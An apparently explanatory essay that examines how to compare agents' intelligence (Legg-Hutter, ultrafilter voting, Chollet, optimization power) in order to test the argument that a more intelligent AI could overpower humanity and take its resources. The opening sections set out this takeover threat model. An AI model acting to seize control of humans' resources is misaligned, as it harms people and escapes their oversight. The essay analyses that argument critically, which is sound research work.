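# What it means for one agent to be more intelligent than a competitor, and which cognitive abilities bring power

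## The question and the terms it needs

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on their expected effects, such as a person, a company, or an AI system. Agents are competitors when they want the same resources, or outcomes that cannot both occur, as when two families bid for one house. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that one agent is more intelligent than its competitors and uses that advantage to take what they have. These arguments raise the questions of what it means for one agent to be more intelligent than another, whether the more intelligent agent in fact gains power, and through which abilities.

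The worry that machines will take control is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control (quoted in Häggström 2021, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*). A recent research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), similarly argues that humanity is on course to build AI systems that substantially outperform human experts in every cognitive domain, and that catastrophe is likely by default. It lists loss of control as one route to catastrophe, along with misuse, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in.

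### The argument and its key phrase

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the usual case for catastrophe in order to list the holes she saw in it. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a response to her essay, boils the case down to three claims: superhuman AI systems will be goal-directed, their goals will be bad, and they will be superior enough to overpower humanity. The claim about overpowering humanity is the one that depends on comparing intelligence. Spelled out, it runs like this:

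1. An AI system may become more intelligent than its competitors, human organisations included.
2. When agents compete for resources, the more intelligent one tends to win.
3. What makes the AI system more intelligent will include the abilities that win such contests.
4. So an AI system more intelligent than its competitors could take control of their resources.

"More intelligent" occurs in every step, but its meaning can change from one step to the next. People usually support step 1 by arguing that the system does better than humans on a long list of tasks, so its average is higher. Step 2 seems plausible because of contests, such as a chess match or a price war, in which one side out-thinks the other. In a contest, "more intelligent" comes close to meaning "better at beating this opponent", and a high average doesn't guarantee that, just as having the best marks in a school doesn't guarantee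 winning at poker.

Step 3 depends on particular abilities, and some of those may not be comparative. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, separates abilities that matter past some absolute level from abilities that matter relative to humans. Knowing that it runs on a computer and that somebody can switch it off is an absolute ability for a system, because the system either understands this or doesn't, however well people understand it. Finding strategies that no human would think of is a relative ability. Step 4 requires an advantage over everyone who would resist, possibly acting together and with all their machines, but the evidence for step 1 may compare the system with only one expert at a time.

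One could define an agent as more intelligent than a competitor if it wins contests for resources. Step 2 would then be true by definition, but step 1 would be harder to support, because exam scores would no longer count as showing that a system is more intelligent.

Critics have made versions of this complaint before. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) finds Nick Bostrom's discussion of intelligence vague. Bostrom is the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known long statement of the danger. His argument relies on an "intelligence explosion", in which a system improves itself and uses each improvement to make further ones. According to the paper, such a system needs to excel only at the tasks involved in raising intelligence, a much shorter list than "virtually all domains".

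Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a related argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They consider the first premise plausible for general intelligence, meaning roughly the whole human range of abilities at a higher level, including the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. They consider the second plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. A program that plays superb chess has this skill but threatens nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion does not follow.

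Häggström answered that instrumental intelligence is enough, because he could think of no aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. He thought this was true even of ethical reflection, because a system that considered changing its goal would judge the change by the goal it already had, and so would seldom change it.

He may well be right about that, but the four steps still have a problem. Skill at reaching goals across a wide range of situations is instrumental, and so is skill at winning one particular struggle over money or territory. An agent can have more of one and less of the other. Häggström himself treats intelligence as having many dimensions, and in a footnote he defines an increase in an agent's intelligence as an increase on at least one dimension and a decrease on none. This rule works for comparing a single agent before and after an upgrade. But two rivals with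 different strengths will often each be better on some dimension, and then neither is more intelligent by this rule.

### Terms

An agent acts in an environment, the situation that it affects and that affects it. A driver's environment includes the road, the weather and the other cars. In AI research, the environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that scores how well things are going, like points in a video game. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) counts the rule for giving rewards as part of the environment. Under this definition, a chess game becomes a different environment if the points go to the loser instead of the winner.

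Utility is a number for how much the agent itself wants an outcome. Reward comes from outside, and the two can part ways: a salesman collects a bonus for every sale, yet what he wants most may be to get home by six. Since outcomes are seldom certain, an agent also needs a way to weigh them. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with one chance in 100 of winning $50 has an expected value of 50 cents, which makes it a bad buy at a dollar for anyone who cares only about the money. Put utilities in place of dollars and the formula is

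EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where *a* is the action, the sum runs over its possible outcomes *o*, P is the probability of each outcome given the action, and U is its utility. As Müller and Cannon point out, the theory prescribes how a rational agent should choose. People often choose otherwise.

A resource is anything useful for many goals that an agent uses up or ties down by using it for one. Money is an example, since money spent on rent cannot also buy groceries. Computing power and time are resources for the same reason. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* uses a broader definition that includes information about the environment. That definition is awkward here because using a fact does not use it up, and counting knowledge as a resource makes it hard to separate what an agent owns from how well it thinks.

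An agent's power is how well its position lets it achieve a wide range of goals. A woman with savings and a free month has more power than she would if she were in debt, whatever her goals are. Because power depends on her position, she can lose it overnight without becoming less intelligent.

In a zero-sum game, one side gains what the other loses, as when two children divide a cake. Most competition is only partly zero-sum. Rival cafés on the same street compete for customers, but both benefit when the street gets busier.

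A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes by making these predictions one after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models.

Superintelligence is the hardest of these terms to define. Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a program that beats every human at Go but can do nothing else does not qualify. The definition does not specify which humans to compare it with, or what equipment they have. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define it as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. Such a system would do better than an entire research field or a large corporation.

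They also restrict the experts to the technology of 2010, because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without this limit, the experts could, in the extreme case, spend their ten years building a superintelligence and give it the problem. Tools are resources, so any comparison with humans has to specify which tools the humans may use.

### Where the research question comes from

Chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, on "cognitive superpowers", begins with humanity's dominance over other species, which Bostrom attributes to slightly better mental faculties. He then names six skills that could help an AI system take over. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an outline from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reduces the chapter to the premise that an early superintelligence could take control of everything useful on the planet, people included, because it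 would have both the mental and the physical means to do so. The two kinds of means should be separated, because a system might have the physical means either because it was clever enough to get them or because somebody handed them over.

Katja Grace's online reading group on the book reached this chapter in November 2014. Her post, *Superintelligence 8*, ends with research directions that she took almost entirely from a list by Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His list was influential in a small field. The survey of research questions credits him for it, and AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* refers readers to it for more questions on "superintelligence strategy".

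One item is a request for metrics of specific important cognitive abilities, including general intelligence. Another concerns the construct validity of intelligence measures that are not modeled on humans. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure; a spelling test has little as a measure of literary talent. The post's example is whether one can get agents that are good at predicting economies but not astronomical events. If skill at prediction carries over between domains, a single figure for intelligence might forecast how an agent would do in an unfamiliar contest; otherwise, every contest needs its own test. The same item includes the question of whether agents that modify themselves while competing tend to converge on one kind of general intelligence.

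In *Project guide*, Grace and Muehlhauser described how a researcher could study the concrete ways an AI system might gain influence over world affairs, by collecting possible mechanisms, checking which are plausible, and working out the details. They told the researcher to assume a system able to outperform humans in any cognitive economic role. That assumption is a reasonable way to start a list of dangers, but it leaves open which abilities matter, because the imagined system has all of them.

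### Two trading firms

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, trade the same shares. Alder has $10 million and its analysts call the market correctly 55% of the time, while Birch has $1 billion and its analysts are right 52% of the time. Each firm makes one trade a day, stakes 1% of its capital, and either wins or loses the amount staked.

Alder's expected profit per trade is (0.55 − 0.45) × $100,000, or $10,000. Birch's is (0.52 − 0.48) × $10 million, or $400,000. Birch therefore expects to make forty times as much per trade, even though its analysts are weaker. If Birch had only Alder's $10 million, its expected profit would drop to $4,000 a trade, less than half of Alder's.

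Alder's capital grows by an expected 0.1% per trade, against 0.04% for Birch. At those rates, Alder's expected capital would catch up with Birch's after about 7,700 trades, which is some thirty years of trading days. Birch would probably respond before then. It could hire Alder's analysts next month, or buy Alder.

Whether Birch or Alder is the more intelligent competitor depends on the measure. Birch is if we compare profits, but Alder is if we compare how well each firm uses a given sum. Someone who has watched Birch's managers plan a takeover may also question why forecasting share prices should be the test.

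A large enough lead in skill might make the difference in capital irrelevant. Arbital illustrates this, without a calculation, with an AI system that could "eat the stock market in a month starting from $1000". That assumes a far larger advantage than Alder's, whose methods would turn $1,000 into an expected $1,021 or so over a month. Readers of Grace's post argued about a similar case. One feared a trading system that gathered trillions of dollars and gave its owners corresponding power. Another thought the world would shut the stock markets permanently, or make buyers turn up in person and sign on paper, before it tolerated such dominance. If that is right, a system that could win every trade might still lose the contest because it lacked the skill to keep the exchanges open.

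## Comparing agents by their success across many environments

One way to compare agents' intelligence is to judge how well they do in a great many situations, since success in a single field, such as share trading, can't settle which agent is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this idea into a formula that gives every agent a single number, with a larger number meaning greater intelligence. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they began by surveying some 70 informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, and concluded that it measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

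### Legg and Hutter's measure

The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments, meaning those whose behaviour a computer program could reproduce. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many heads two 50-cent coins will show when tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head. It is right half the time, so the expected reward is 50 cents a round. If the coins are biased, another guess may be better, and a good agent would work that out from the results.

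Which agent earns more total reward can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another experiments for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. To avoid choosing one rule for weighing early rewards against later ones in every environment, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so each environment determines how its own rewards are spread over time.

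There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment μ, and each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program.

The reason for favouring simple environments is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test will answer that 10 comes next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but the next number it gives is 58. An agent that expects simple patterns tends to do well in simple environments, and this raises its score because those environments carry more weight. Simple does not mean easy, however, since an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward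 whatever the agent does is complex, yet no agent can fail in it.

Suppose there were only three environments, and two agents could expect these rewards:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the shortest programs are 1, 3 and 3 bits long, the weights are 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8. A scores 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.50, and B scores 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.45. A is more intelligent by this measure, although B does far better in two of the three environments.

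### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

A program's length depends on the programming language, which the theory calls the reference machine. Suppose another machine has a built-in command for environment 2, so that the lengths become 3, 1 and 3 bits. A now scores about 0.24 and B about 0.56, so changing the machine has reversed the ranking without any change in the agents.

In this example, A leads only if environment 1 has more than 60% of the total weight. The first machine gives that environment two thirds of the weight, and the second gives it one sixth.

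For most uses of K, the choice of machine hardly matters. A program for one machine will run on another if a translator comes before it, so the values of K on the two machines differ by at most the length of the translator. A 10-bit translator is trivial next to a program of a million bits. But the formula puts K in an exponent, so those 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter conceded that a new reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a suitable machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any single chosen environment.

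Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how bad this can get in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had devised earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with events so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it gets the highest possible score as long as it and the measure use the same machine.

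Their construction starts from any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They define an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. Then they choose a machine that gives this environment a very large weight. An AIXI built on that machine starts out almost certain that acting would end its reward forever, so it does nothing unless the reward it expects from doing nothing is already close to zero. It never discovers its mistake, because it would have to act to do so.

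The same trick works for much worse policies, so an AIXI built on the wrong machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured on an ordinary machine. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum when measured on a suitably chosen machine.

Leike and Hutter agree that such contrived machines are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require short translators between the chosen machine and an ordinary one, but this can still allow contrived machines. If AIXI abandons its policy only when it expects a reward below one in a thousand, the contrived machine needs just 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The proposal also does not specify which machine counts as ordinary.

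Under Häggström's rule, one agent is more intelligent than another if it is better on some dimension and worse on none. This rule needs no weights, but if every computable environment is a dimension, it never ranks any agent above another. Leike and Hutter prove this with what they call "buddy environments". If two agents act differently at some point, some environment gives the first agent full reward forever from that point on and the second agent nothing, and another environment does the reverse.

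A Legg-Hutter score always depends on a decision about which environments matter most. This may not make much difference when comparing people, since someone who does well on one intelligence test tends to do well on others. There is less reason to expect that consistency when comparing a person with a machine. Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score. They noted that much of the human brain is set up to process information from human senses, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might do as well as a human on their measure. We therefore can't yet use the score to tell whether an AI system is more intelligent than the people it competes with.

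### Letting environments vote

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, compares two agents by treating each environment as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it. Neither agent gets a score. He ignores the size of the lead because multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 leaves it essentially the same environment. Chess ratings likewise depend on who won, however decisive the win was.

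The obvious way to count the votes is by simple majority, but this can fail with as few as three environments:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Agent C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A does better than B in environments 1 and 3, B does better than C in environments 1 and 2, and C does better than A in environments 2 and 3. If the agent that does better in most environments counts as more intelligent, then A is more intelligent than B, B is more intelligent than C, and C is more intelligent than A. The three agents never meet, so this cycle comes only from counting environments, unlike the cycles that can arise among players of a game.

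This is hard to fix because of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections. Suppose finitely many voters rank three or more candidates. If a voting method respects unanimous preferences and compares any two candidates only by how the voters rank those two, it can always produce a consistent ranking only if a single voter dictates the result. Here the environments are the voters, so a single environment would dictate how agents are ranked. That would be a poor test of intelligence because, as Alexander shows, for any agent in any one environment, there is another agent that earns the same reward by reciting the same actions and ignoring everything it observes.

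With infinitely many voters there is a way out, which the economists Kirman and Sondermann described in 1972. It uses an ultrafilter, a rule that specifies which sets of environments are big enough to win a vote. The rule has to meet four conditions:

- The empty set does not win.
- A winning set still wins if more environments join it.
- For any set of environments, either that set wins or the set of all the others does.
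- If two sets win, the environments that belong to both also form a winning set.

The last condition is odd, since two ordinary majorities may have only one voter in common. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it prevents cycles in the ranking. Suppose A beats B in every environment of one winning set, and B beats C in every environment of another. Then A beats C in every environment that belongs to both sets. The condition makes these shared environments a winning set, so A ranks above C. Simple majority breaks the condition in the table above, where environments 1 and 3 form a winning set, and so do 1 and 2, but environment 1 alone does not.

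On a list of three environments, every ultrafilter is a dictatorship, meaning that a single environment decides how agents compare. An infinite list also allows "free" ultrafilters, under which no single environment decides. Alexander proves that under any free ultrafilter, every two agents are comparable and the ranking is transitive.

He also proves theorems about teams. His simplest team of A and B looks at the first observation, then acts as A if it is an even number and as B if it is odd. If A ranks above A′ and B ranks above B′, then the team of A and B ranks above the team of A′ and B′. This may sound obvious, but it fails for averages. Suppose these are the rewards in environments that start with an even or an odd observation:

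| | Even | Odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| A′ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B′ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

A and B each average more than twice as much as their counterparts. But their team uses each member where that member is weak, so it earns 0.4 in every environment, while the other team earns 0.5.

Another, less welcome theorem of his shows that a team of this kind always ranks exactly level with one of its members. If A earns 1 in even environments and 0 in odd ones, and B does the opposite, their team earns 1 everywhere but ranks no higher than the better-ranked member. A company can do more than any of its employees partly because it gives each job to the person who does it best. A ranking that doesn't count this gain is badly suited to comparing an AI system with a human organisation.

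A larger problem with the method is that, under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments can decide the ranking. A could do worse than B in the first billion environments and still rank above it. People can test only finitely many environments, so no test could settle the ranking. By contrast, Alexander observes that environments with programs of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the Legg-Hutter score, although almost all environments have longer programs.

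Voting doesn't remove the arbitrary choice either. If A does better in every even-numbered environment on the list and B in every odd-numbered one, some free ultrafilters rank A higher and others rank B higher. Alexander accepts this and treats the ultrafilter as a stand-in for choices that any comparison has to make, such as how much risk to tolerate. If environments can take rewards away, whether an agent that stops once it has earned enough is more intelligent than one that carries on can depend on that choice.

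The ranking cannot be computed, because it requires a free ultrafilter, and mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can write one down. The Legg-Hutter score is also uncomputable, because no program can find K for every environment, but researchers can try to approximate it by testing agents on a sample of environments. Alexander calls his comparisons purely theoretical. They are useful for proving results, such as the theorems about teams, that nobody has managed to prove about more practical measures.

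### Comparing agents by how efficiently they learn

Both methods measure only the reward an agent earns, not how it acquired its skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. It defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

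Each task contributes roughly this much to a system's score:

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over all the tasks and allows for different courses of training. Skill is the level of performance that counts as solving the task, and value is how much the evaluators care about the task. The other three terms refer to the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that program that the system starts with. Experience, measured on the same scale, is the relevant new information that the system gets from training, so repetition that teaches it nothing does not count. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program that the system still has to supply, given what it started with and the shortest program that handles all the training cases.

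Suppose two systems learn the same task to the same standard. The first starts with 10% of the solution, gets 30% from training and works out the remaining 60%. Its ratio of what it worked out to what it was given is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. The second starts with 80%, gets 10% from training and works out the last 10%, so its ratio is 0.1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11. By this measure, the first system is more than thirteen times as intelligent on this task, although both perform equally well.

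Legg and Hutter's measure could easily rank these two the other way round, since the second system's built-in knowledge may let it collect rewards from the first round. Their measure favours fast learners to some extent, because an agent that learns sooner can start earning sooner, but it doesn't penalise knowledge that the agent had from the start. Even an enormous table of precomputed answers would get a high score if it worked in enough environments. On Chollet's measure, the table would score close to zero, because it leaves almost nothing to work out.

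Chollet also rejects a single scale for all possible agents. He cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that any two optimization algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter had replied to an earlier use of this theorem that it doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight all environments equally. That is correct, but how agents rank then depends on the weights.

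Chollet argues that human intelligence is quite specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. He therefore measures intelligence over a chosen range of tasks, and proposes the range that matters to humans. This choice plays the same role as the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula, but it is easier to see and to argue about.

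*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that. Chollet himself does not claim to have found the one true definition.

His conditions for a fair comparison are a bigger obstacle here. Both systems must be able to learn the same tasks and reach the skill level at which they are compared, and they should start from similar knowledge. He thinks it makes no sense to compare the efficiency of systems that end up at vastly different levels. But arguments about AI catastrophe concern a system that reaches levels of skill humans never reach. One could still compare how efficiently humans and the system reach human level, but that would not show what the system can do beyond it.

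A measure of learning efficiency is also more useful for predicting long contests in changing conditions than for predicting a single encounter. If two law firms meet in court tomorrow, the one that already knows the law has the advantage, even if it took twenty years to learn it. But if parliament replaces the law next month, the firm that learns faster may win.

### A specialist against a generalist

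IBM built Deep Blue to play chess, and it can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very simple learning program that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action. Nine times out of ten the program takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random.

A simple program that does slightly better than chance in a huge number of environments ranks higher than Deep Blue. Deep Blue does extremely well at chess, but describing chess takes a fairly long program, so chess has little weight. The simple program's environments include very simple ones, which have a lot of weight. The order could reverse if the environments were described on a machine with a built-in command for chess.

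The result of Alexander's method depends on the list of environments. He describes a list made up entirely of chess games against different programs, and Deep Blue would presumably come out ahead on it. If a broad list contains only finitely many chess games, those games don't affect the result under a free ultrafilter.

Deep Blue does badly on Chollet's measure because its skill is built in and it cannot learn other tasks. But if chess is the only task, there is no fair way to compare Deep Blue with the simple program, because that program would never get near Deep Blue's level.

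With a broad choice of environments, all three methods tend to favour the generalist over Deep Blue, even though Deep Blue would win every game of chess between them. That may be the right ranking for struggles over resources, because competition for money or territory seldom has fixed rules. Legg and Hutter note that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. A specialist does best when it can keep the contest within its specialty, as when a company that is good at litigation takes every dispute to court.

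### Environments that contain the competitor

An environment can include an opponent, as Alexander's chess games do. Suppose A always beats B at some game, and each agent draws against a copy of itself. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Then A does better than B both in the environment where the opponent is A and in the one where it is B. Against A, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0. Against B, A scores 1 and B scores 0.5.

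A's superiority over B therefore counts in A's favour, but only in two of infinitely many environments. Under a free ultrafilter, two environments make no difference. The Legg-Hutter score gives simpler environments more weight, and an environment that contains a capable opponent needs a program roughly as long as the opponent's own. If that program is a million bits long, the environment's weight is 2^(−1,000,000). So an agent's results against capable rivals can have almost no effect on its general score, even though the claim that the more intelligent agent tends to win is about those results.

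A fixed list also leaves out opponents that have prepared for a particular agent. Real competitors study each other in advance, as when a boxer watches films of an opponent's fights. An opponent on the list can adapt to what an agent does during the game, but it starts from the same program whichever agent it meets, so it cannot have prepared for this one. Alexander and Pedersen mention versions of the framework in which the environment can secretly simulate the agent, which would allow for an opponent that had obtained the agent's code. One would still have to decide how much weight to give such opponents.

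Finally, each environment on the list starts every agent in the same position, but real competitors rarely start level, as Alder and its far richer rival Birch show. One agent may also run on far more computing power than another, a difference that Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out of their definition. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. An AI system could therefore overtake a competitor on their measure simply because its owner bought more computers.

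## Separating intelligence from the resources an agent holds

If a system's score rises when its owner buys more computers, the score measures the owner's wealth as well as the system's intelligence. The informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals has the same fault. The people who achieve their goals on the largest scale are mostly rulers, and by that definition Stalin may have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. He was a capable politician, but he got his way largely because he held an office whose orders other people obeyed. A definition such as skill at abstract reasoning is too narrow, because it would rank mathematicians above presidents, even though mathematicians have rarely won struggles over territory.

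The economist Robin Hanson made a similar objection about money in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed to measure a mind by how improbable its achievements are. Hanson pointed out that wealth and power also let people achieve improbable things. Another reader answered that wealth is just a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone is using the intelligence of the engineers who designed it. That is true of phones, but it doesn't help to measure the buyer's intelligence. It also doesn't cover everything wealth can do, since the owner of the only well in a village will get his way in many matters without anybody having thought hard.

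A reader of Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Optimization* (2008) gave the example of a person who might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard. On a desert island, the same person, with the same brain, could build a wooden bicycle at best.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's measure requires a ranking of the possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences, and a way to say what share of all the possibilities any group of outcomes makes up. In the simplest case one just counts them. Take the outcome the agent achieved, add every other outcome it likes at least as much, and divide by the total number. The result is the probability that a random pick would have done at least as well. Then

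optimization power = log₂(1 ÷ share of outcomes at least as good)

Suppose a conference organiser can choose among 1,024 timetables. If she gets her favourite, the share of timetables she likes at least as much is 1/1,024, and her optimization power is 10 bits because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If she gets her 64th favourite, the share is 1/16 and her optimization power is 4 bits. Each extra bit halves the share, so an outcome in the best millionth of the possibilities represents about 20 bits.

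Because the measure uses only rankings, it can compare agents that want different things. One agent's utility of 50 can't be compared directly with another's 80, because adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves its choices unchanged. If the organiser's colleague wants a different timetable, we can check where the final timetable falls in each of their rankings. If it is her favourite and his 64th choice, she achieved 10 bits and he achieved 4.

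The measure depends on knowing what the agent wants. After any 30 coin tosses, someone could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence and achieved 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky answers that assuming a mind with preferences must improve predictions enough to justify the extra assumption. His example in *Optimization* is a chess game against Deep Blue, whose victory is much easier to predict than its moves.

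Rare outcomes aren't always valuable. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objects that an AI system is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. One reader imagined a problem in which half of all solutions have at least 99% of the highest possible value. One bit is enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits can add at most one percentage point. The reader attributed this to the problem, not to a fault in the measure. That seems right, but it means a lead in bits can be no help against a competitor.

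Rare outcomes aren't always hard to produce. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) suggested the task of writing ten million binary digits in which no two neighbours are the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code could do it. Ten million digits that play as a pleasant song count as fewer bits, because many more strings qualify, but the song is harder to compose. Yudkowsky replied that the digits look easy only because the reader's mind has already found the short program. Someone who could only try strings at random and learn whether each one passed would find the digits harder than the song.

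This reply supports using bits to measure results, but it leaves out the work that went into those results. A program that tries every possibility will eventually find the best one, so with unlimited time it gets the highest possible score. If it runs out of time before producing anything, it scores zero. In the 2012 discussion, one participant thought this showed that the measure was badly defined. Another replied that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm alone. That makes the score well defined, but accepting it also means accepting Hanson's point, because the score then counts intelligence and resources together.

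### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not simply as optimization power. "Cross-domain" means the agent can reach its goals through many parts of the world, including parts it did not previously know about. For example, people who dig miles underground for geothermal energy to light their homes have the same goal as a candle-maker, but they achieve it through physics the candle-maker never suspected.

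"Efficient" means that an agent rates lower if it uses more resources to get the same result. Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. He regards evolution as stupid by human standards because it has used far more time and material than human engineers have, even though they can't yet build a butterfly. He argues that engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce far better designs than biology has. By this standard, Legg and Hutter's rat, which has a much smaller brain than a human but solves problems equally well, would be more intelligent than the human.

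Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense, and an example from Yudkowsky supports this objection. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but the second is probably much better designed.

Blind search shows why. A program that tries *r* options at random and keeps the best will typically end up with something in about the best 1/*r* of the possibilities, which is worth about log₂(*r*) bits. Doubling the tries adds only one bit. To get from 40 bits to 80, the program would need about a trillion times as many tries, whereas the better mind in Yudkowsky's example needed only twice as many operations.

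Dividing by resources also makes an agent look less intelligent whenever it gets more of them. Blind search produces about 10 bits from a thousand tries and 20 bits from a million, so its bits per try fall by a factor of 500 even though the program hasn't changed.

Hanson proposed that Yudkowsky think in terms of a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on inputs. A bakery's output depends on its bakers, ovens and flour. A third baker may add many loaves if an oven is idle, but hardly any otherwise. For a mind, the inputs would include time and computing power, and the function would also depend on features of the mind itself. One could then ask how much the output changes when one input or feature changes and the rest stay the same. Some of the mind's features would make up its intelligence, though it isn't obvious which.

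Yudkowsky replied that a rate of change also divides extra output by extra resources, and asked whether it was much less naive. It is an improvement, because the rate can differ at every level of resources, while a single quotient treats every unit as equally productive. His other doubts are harder to answer. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, so it is unclear how to count output that consists of information. Valuing inputs and outputs at market prices would make the measure only as good as the investors who set those prices, and nobody could use it to measure the intelligence of the economy itself. And if a system would rather have one unit of memory than two of processing power, an observer can't tell whether memory is worth that much or whether the system uses its processors badly.

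He conceded, however, that he really wanted to order minds by how well they perform with the same resources, and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs cannot be ranked. One agent would rank above another if it did at least as well with every amount of resources, and better with some amount. If each did better than the other with some amount, neither would rank higher.

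### The resource handicap

Suppose agents A and B are working on the same problem, and each may use *r* units of some resource, such as hours on a computer.

A achieves 10 + 0.5 × log₂(*r*) bits

B achieves 6 + log₂(*r*) bits

B might be a program that starts with a shortlist of the best 1/64 of the options, which is worth 6 bits, and then tries items on the list at random. A's first idea is much better than B's, but A needs four times the resources for each further bit, perhaps because its later ideas resemble the first.

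| Units each agent has | A's result | B's result | Units B needs to match A | Resource handicap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits | 6 bits | 16 | 16 |
| 16 | 12 bits | 10 bits | 64 | 4 |
| 256 | 14 bits | 14 bits | 256 | 1 |

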